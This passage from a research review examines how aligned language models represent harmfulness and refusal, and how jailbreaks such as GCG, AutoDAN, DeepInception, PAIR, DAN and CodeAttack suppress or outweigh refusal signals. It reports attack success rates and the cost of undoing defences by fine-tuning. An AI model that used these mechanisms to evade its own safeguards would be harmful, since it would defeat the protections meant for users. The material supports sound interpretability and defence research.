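They then tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's hidden states while it runs. Adding either direction made versions of Qwen2, Llama-2 and Llama-3 refuse harmless requests. This result alone doesn't distinguish the two directions, since a direction could cause refusals either by making the model represent the request as harmful or by directly making the words of a refusal more likely.

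The reply inversion task distinguishes these possibilities. The team added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. The model therefore has to give an agreeable word when it judges a request harmful and a word that resembles a refusal when it judges the request harmless.

| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after steering with the harmfulness direction | Answer after steering with the refusal direction |
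|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (making a cake) | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Harmful (making a bomb) | "Certainly" | "No" (direction reversed) | "No" (direction added) |

Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer as a changed judgement would. Steering with the refusal direction pushed the answer towards "No" in both cases, even where "No" meant that the harmful request was harmless. These results were typical, but steering with the refusal direction sometimes changed the judgement as well.

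Making a model treat a harmless request as harmful also makes it refuse, but pushing it to refuse generally doesn't make it judge the request to be harmful. This is what one would expect if recognition feeds into refusal, and it is better evidence for the association stage than anything in the 2024 paper. However, answering "No" to a question is different from declining to help, so the refusal direction may promote negative words in general. The experiments also used aligned models, so they show that the link exists after training but not when it formed. A later training method, *HARC* (2026), is meant to tie the two directions more closely together.

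### What training changes

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), by Zhou et al. and three others, returns to the role of pretraining. An attention head is one of several parallel parts of a layer's attention step. The team looked for the ten heads that mattered most for safety in Llama-2-7b-chat and in Vicuna-7b, which share a base model, and found that the two sets overlapped considerably. When the team put the base model's attention weights back into the aligned model, the model remained nearly as safe. The heads that help with refusals thus seem to come mostly from pretraining, and much of the effect of safety training must come from changes elsewhere, presumably in the MLPs.

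That may not hold for every kind of training. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on examples that also spell out the reasoning behind each safety decision, and ORPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Ordinary fine-tuning, ORPO and training with reasoning examples all moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In every model, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction was largest around layers 22 to 30 with ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, then shrank. With reasoning examples, the gap grew gradually without a sharp peak. Aligned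 models may therefore have a distinct association stage in the middle layers only when trained with certain methods.

The components that most affected refusal also varied. In Llama, a single attention head had the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning, while MLPs had the largest effect after the other two methods. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effect after all three methods. The comparison with ORPO is imperfect because Nguyen and colleagues had to use a different set of prompts to obtain pairs of answers. They also tested only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. In addition, 7% of the harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

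One of their results supports Zhou and colleagues' advice to strengthen the middle layers. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, steering towards refusal in layers 22 to 26 lowered the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points. Steering in the layers with the greatest causal effect on refusal, most of which come later, lowered it by only 5.8 points. In Llama, however, steering quickly destroyed the model's ability to answer general knowledge questions.

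More training does not always strengthen the link. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examined Dolci, an open collection of training data that includes pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request. Models from the Llama and Olmo families refused fewer harmful requests after training on these preferences than after supervised fine-tuning alone. They also refused fewer harmless requests, which suggests a general shift away from refusing.

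Bhalla and colleagues tried to counter this by steering the model towards refusal during training. This backfired in one version, where the refusal direction had less effect on the trained model than before. They suspect that the model learns to work around the steering when the data rewards compliance.

### One refusal direction or several

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as missing information or a task they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 types of refusal in three aligned models. They compared the directions in detail in Gemma, where typical cosine similarities were only 0.4 to 0.6 and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

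Yet steering along these directions had much the same effect. The team used 200 prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless ones. Steering along nearly any direction raised both refusal rates, often to almost 100%. One exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both rates close to 50%. Rates near 100% leave little room for the directions to differ, but Joad and colleagues describe the same trade-off with weaker steering.

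The directions differed more in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it was not human, and another made it briefly express confusion. To find out why, the team used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few simpler features. They found a core of features common to many types of refusal and a larger number tied to particular styles or subjects.

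This makes the single refusal direction a useful simplification, at least for models that answer straight away. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that simple steering is less dependable when a model reasons in writing first. The shared core also suggests that the link Zhou and colleagues describe is one of several routes to refusal. A model can refuse because it recognises harm or because it doesn't understand the request, which may be why the older base models so often refused by saying they weren't able to do the task.

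## What jailbreaks change inside the model

Zhou and colleagues argue that jailbreaks leave a model's recognition of harm intact but stop it from leading to refusal, and that this failure occurs in the association stage.

### Sorting prompts into three classes

The team made jailbroken versions of harmful requests with three methods. GCG is a search algorithm that adds a string of mostly meaningless characters, AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt through many small variations, and DeepInception places the request inside layers of fiction. The team trained its two probes to sort the hidden states of ten aligned models into three classes: jailbroken, plain harmful and ordinary. By the sixth layer, both probes were at least 97% accurate in every model.

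Zhou and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are unlikely to deceive the "ethical concepts" from pretraining. But jailbroken prompts were a separate class, so a probe could identify them by their form, such as a string of odd characters or a fictional frame. The probe would score just as well if the model treated every jailbroken request as harmless. The result shows that jailbroken and plain harmful prompts have different hidden states, whereas the conclusion depends on the two having something in common.

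The logit lens readings have a similar problem. Jailbreaks clearly change the response the model is forming, but a model that had failed to recognise the harm would also shift towards compliance. In Vicuna-7b, jailbreaks made compliant openers such as "Sure" and "Step" appear in the middle layers. In one Mistral model the readings were mixed, and in models with stronger safety training, refusal words ranked highest again in later layers.

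### Overwriting a middle-layer state

Zhou and colleagues tested the association stage directly with an experiment they call Logit Grafting. While a model processed a harmful prompt, they replaced one of its middle-layer hidden states with a state from harmless prompts. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna-7b, but only from 0% to 2% in Llama-2-7b-chat.

The jump in Vicuna shows that later layers act on this hidden state. It doesn't show that jailbreaks work by changing it, because the replacement removes everything the state contained, including any sign that the request was harmful. Under a jailbreak, the model could instead fail to refuse because it never detected the harm in the first place.

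The experiment also produced some evidence against the account. The team made the same replacement in jailbroken prompts. If jailbreaks worked only through the overwritten state, plain and jailbroken requests should have had the same attack success rate afterwards, but the rates differed.

| Model | Plain requests after replacement | Jailbroken requests after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2% | 21% |
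| Llama-2-13b-chat | 2% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 24% | 34% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.1 | 82% | 82% |
| Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2 | 40% | 76% |
| Vicuna-7b | 79% | 91% |
| Vicuna-13b | 73% | 85% |

The rates match in only one model. In the others, the jailbreaks must also have acted through something that the replacement did not change. This might include the hidden states of earlier tokens, which later layers can still use, or the rest of the answer, since the team intervened only on its first token.

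A more informative test would be to undo a jailbreak's effect on the middle layers and see whether the model refuses again. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, did something close to this with four chat models (Qwen1.5-14B, MPT-7B and two versions of Vicuna). For each type of jailbreak, they averaged the difference it made to a middle layer's hidden states. They then subtracted this average while the model processed successful jailbreaks of the same and other types. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 14%, depending on the model and on which average they subtracted. Subtracting random numbers of the same overall size left the rate at 57 to 71%.

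This is good evidence that quite different jailbreaks make a similar change in the middle layers. But that change could be a loss of the model's recognition that a request is harmful, a loss of refusal, or some of each. If it includes a general push away from refusing, subtracting it would make a model more likely to refuse, regardless of what the jailbreak originally did.

### Whether the model still registers harm

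Ball and colleagues next examined how jailbreaks affect a model's recognition of harmful requests. They had ChatGPT rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones in similar words, and used the average difference between the hidden states for the two sets as a harmfulness direction. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks scored clearly lower along this direction than plain harmful requests. The drop was largest in Vicuna-13b and much smaller in MPT-7B.

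However, the jailbreaks that lowered the score more were not always more effective. Two of the 25 types that Ball and colleagues collected, which bury the harmful request among harmless writing tasks, tended to lower the score most. One of these succeeded on only 30 to 63% of requests, depending on the model, while a role-play jailbreak that barely lowered the score in Qwen succeeded on 97%. Ball and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest that jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

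A stricter version of the three-way test is to train a probe only on plain prompts and then apply it to jailbroken ones, so that it can't learn what a jailbreak looks like. Two teams ran this test and got nearly opposite results.

In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) trained classifiers at every layer to distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model refused, using prompts that people had typed into an online demo of Vicuna. They then applied the classifiers to jailbreaks that the model failed to refuse. In Llama-2 and Vicuna, the classifiers identified more than 80% of these jailbreaks as harmful at layers up to the twelfth, but did worse in later layers. Plots of the hidden states also showed jailbreaks starting out near harmful prompts and drifting towards harmless ones, as Zhou and colleagues' account predicts.

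He, Wang and colleagues found almost the reverse in *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026; an earlier version was released in 2024 as *JailbreakLens*). They trained three kinds of probe on matched pairs of harmful and safe prompts, then applied them to seven jailbreak strategies in five Llama and Vicuna models. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as safe. In the last ten, the classifications varied by strategy. In Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, the probes still classified DeepInception as safe but classified AutoDAN as harmful.

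The different training prompts may explain much of this disagreement. Probes often fail on unfamiliar prompts, and jailbreaks are usually longer and stranger than plain requests. How an early-layer probe classifies a jailbreak may therefore depend on what the harmful examples in its training set looked like. Some of the harmful prompts from the Vicuna demo may have been failed jailbreaks. The 80% figure also covers only jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers would flag harmless prompts of similar length and style.

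The late-layer results have a different problem, which is that the probes may have measured refusal. He and colleagues applied the logit lens to the directions found by two of their probes and got words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. They take this as confirmation that the probes track safety, but the words fit refusal equally well. They also took the hidden states from the last token of the prompt, where refusal is easiest to detect. Ball and colleagues similarly used a token that marks the end of the instruction, and they acknowledge that other work links this position to refusal. When they averaged over all the tokens instead, the drop in harmfulness was smaller in every model except MPT-7B.

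Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by measuring harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the prompt. They tested jailbreaks based on meaningless suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates. Refusal scores were low overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some of the jailbreaks. Similarly, fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests reversed the refusals but had minimal impact on the harmfulness signal. These are the clearest cases in which a model's recognition of harm persists without refusal, although only some of the jailbreaks showed this pattern.

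### Three attacks, three patterns

*HARC* (2026) applied the same two measurements to one attack from each of three families. DAN tells the model to play a character without rules, PAIR uses a second language model to rephrase the request until the attack succeeds, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. In Llama-3.1-8B, successful examples of the three attacks gave different measurements before the model produced its first token.

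| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns. Only DAN fits the three-stage account. CodeAttack looks like a failure to recognize harm, since its prompts fall close to harmless ones on both measures. This may be partly because the team found its directions using harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from a collection of ordinary chats, and neither set had much in common with a programming task.

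Under PAIR, unlike the other two attacks, the model complies even though the refusal signal is present. *HARC* describes successful attacks as suppressing the refusal direction, which doesn't fit its own PAIR result. He et al. had seen something similar in Llama-2-7b-chat. They identified one attention head that promotes refusal words and another that promotes compliant ones, and measured each head's activity relative to its usual level on harmful or safe prompts.

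| Jailbreak | Refusal head | Compliance head |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 100% | 98% |
| GCG | 100% | 98% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% |
| GPTFuzz | 28% | 7% |
| AutoDAN | 76% | 2% |

He et al. report that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen compliance. But in this model, PAIR and GCG left the refusal head at full strength, and GPTFuzz and AutoDAN barely activated the compliance head. A jailbreak may therefore succeed by outweighing the refusal signal rather than removing it.

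Zhou et al. also found that jailbreaks with a larger effect on the two kinds of head scored as safer on the probes, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. Some of this correlation is built into the method, because the team used the probes' directions to choose the words and the words to choose the heads, and the heads' output feeds into the hidden states that the probes classify.

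### What happens during the answer

All of these measurements stop before the answer begins, as does the three-stage account, which treats the opening words as decisive. But some jailbroken models start to refuse and then comply. In two examples in the appendix of Zhou et al., Mistral and Vicuna open with a disclaimer and then carry out the request. He et al. followed an AutoDAN example token by token and found that the refusal head was active during the opening apology, then became less active as the model began to help. In such cases, the link between recognition and refusal seems to have worked only at the start of the answer.

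*HARC* also infers that a model can recognise harmful content while generating it, but too late to change course. The paper computed new harmfulness and refusal directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. Answers to DAN and PAIR prompts looked much like other harmful answers along both directions, even though PAIR prompts had shown no sign of harm before the answer began. Answers to CodeAttack prompts gave a weaker signal but were still distinct from harmless answers. The comparison may overstate how clear the signal is, because it uses the token at which each type of attack scored highest.

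In *Bleeding Pathways*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues report an apparently opposite trend, in which the hidden states of harmful and safe answers become harder to tell apart as the model generates more text. They argue that this forces the model to decide early whether to comply and makes it worse at detecting harmful intent that emerges later.

An earlier version of that work, *Align in Depth* (2025), measured the probability that models assigned to each token of a set of harmful answers. The aligned version of Llama-3-8B gave the first token a very low probability. But it gave the second through eighth tokens about the same probability as the base model did, and sometimes a higher one. Safety training had therefore made it much less likely to start a harmful answer, but not to continue one. The answers came from a dataset, so the models might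 behave differently with text they generated themselves.

The two findings about answers are compatible if the harmfulness signal returns early and then weakens. *HARC* examined only the first 32 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues tracked how separation changes through an answer. Either way, an explanation of jailbreaks has to cover more than the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

### Defences as tests of the account

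Zhou and colleagues advised developers to strengthen the link from recognition to refusal. If that link is what jailbreaks break, strengthening it should make a model harder to jailbreak. *HARC* tries to do this by fine-tuning a model with what it calls a coupling loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce. For a harmful prompt, the penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction, and m is a target value. If m is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a p_harm of 0.6 but a p_ref of −0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.6, so training raises only the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, training penalizes any positive value of either signal. The team applies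 the same idea to the opening of the answer. It also trains the model to produce refusals and to keep its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

HARC cut the average attack success rate over four jailbreaks from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rates only to 15.7% and 25.7%. It also made the Llama model refuse 24% of the harmless prompts in one test, compared with 11% before training and 3.5% with HARC. HARC's gains therefore don't come only from training on more examples of refusals.

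This supports the advice more strongly than the explanation behind it. Despite its name, the coupling loss raises the two signals separately and has no term that ties them together, so some of the benefit could come from better recognition of harmful requests or a greater general readiness to refuse them. The harmfulness and refusal directions did become more alike in the trained layers, which suggests that some coupling took place. In Llama, these were layers 25 to 28 of 32, somewhat later than the association stage that Zhou and colleagues describe in Llama-2-7b-chat.

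The HARC defence cut PAIR's success rate on Llama from 47% to 6%, but CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. The team attributes the smaller drop to CodeAttack prompts producing almost no harmfulness or refusal signal for training to amplify. Strengthening the link between recognising harm and refusing can't help much if the model barely recognises the harm. The team did not test HARC against attackers who know how it works, and someone who can retrain the model can undo it with about 160 harmful examples.

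Zhang and colleagues focus on the response instead. Their defence, DeepAlign, trains a model to keep harmful and harmless hidden states apart partway through its answer. They report that it cut the success rates of nine kinds of jailbreak to zero or nearly zero, with less than a 1% loss in performance on standard tasks. If a model can recover this late, its first few words don't have to determine whether a jailbreak succeeds.

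Other defences leave the model unchanged and use its hidden states to detect attacks. Zhao, Dou and Huang count how many of their early-layer classifiers flag a prompt, and make the model refuse if the count passes a threshold. This cut attack success by about 85% across ten jailbreaks and three older models. However, the method relies on jailbreaks having early-layer hidden states close to those of harmful prompts, and He and colleagues found the opposite for most of the jailbreaks they probed.

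Latent Guard, from Zhao and colleagues, instead checks whether a request's hidden state is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On persuasion-based jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. It kept working after the model was fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. Both detectors show that hidden states contain information that the model does not act on, but Latent Guard would probably miss jailbreaks like CodeAttack, which leave little harmfulness signal.
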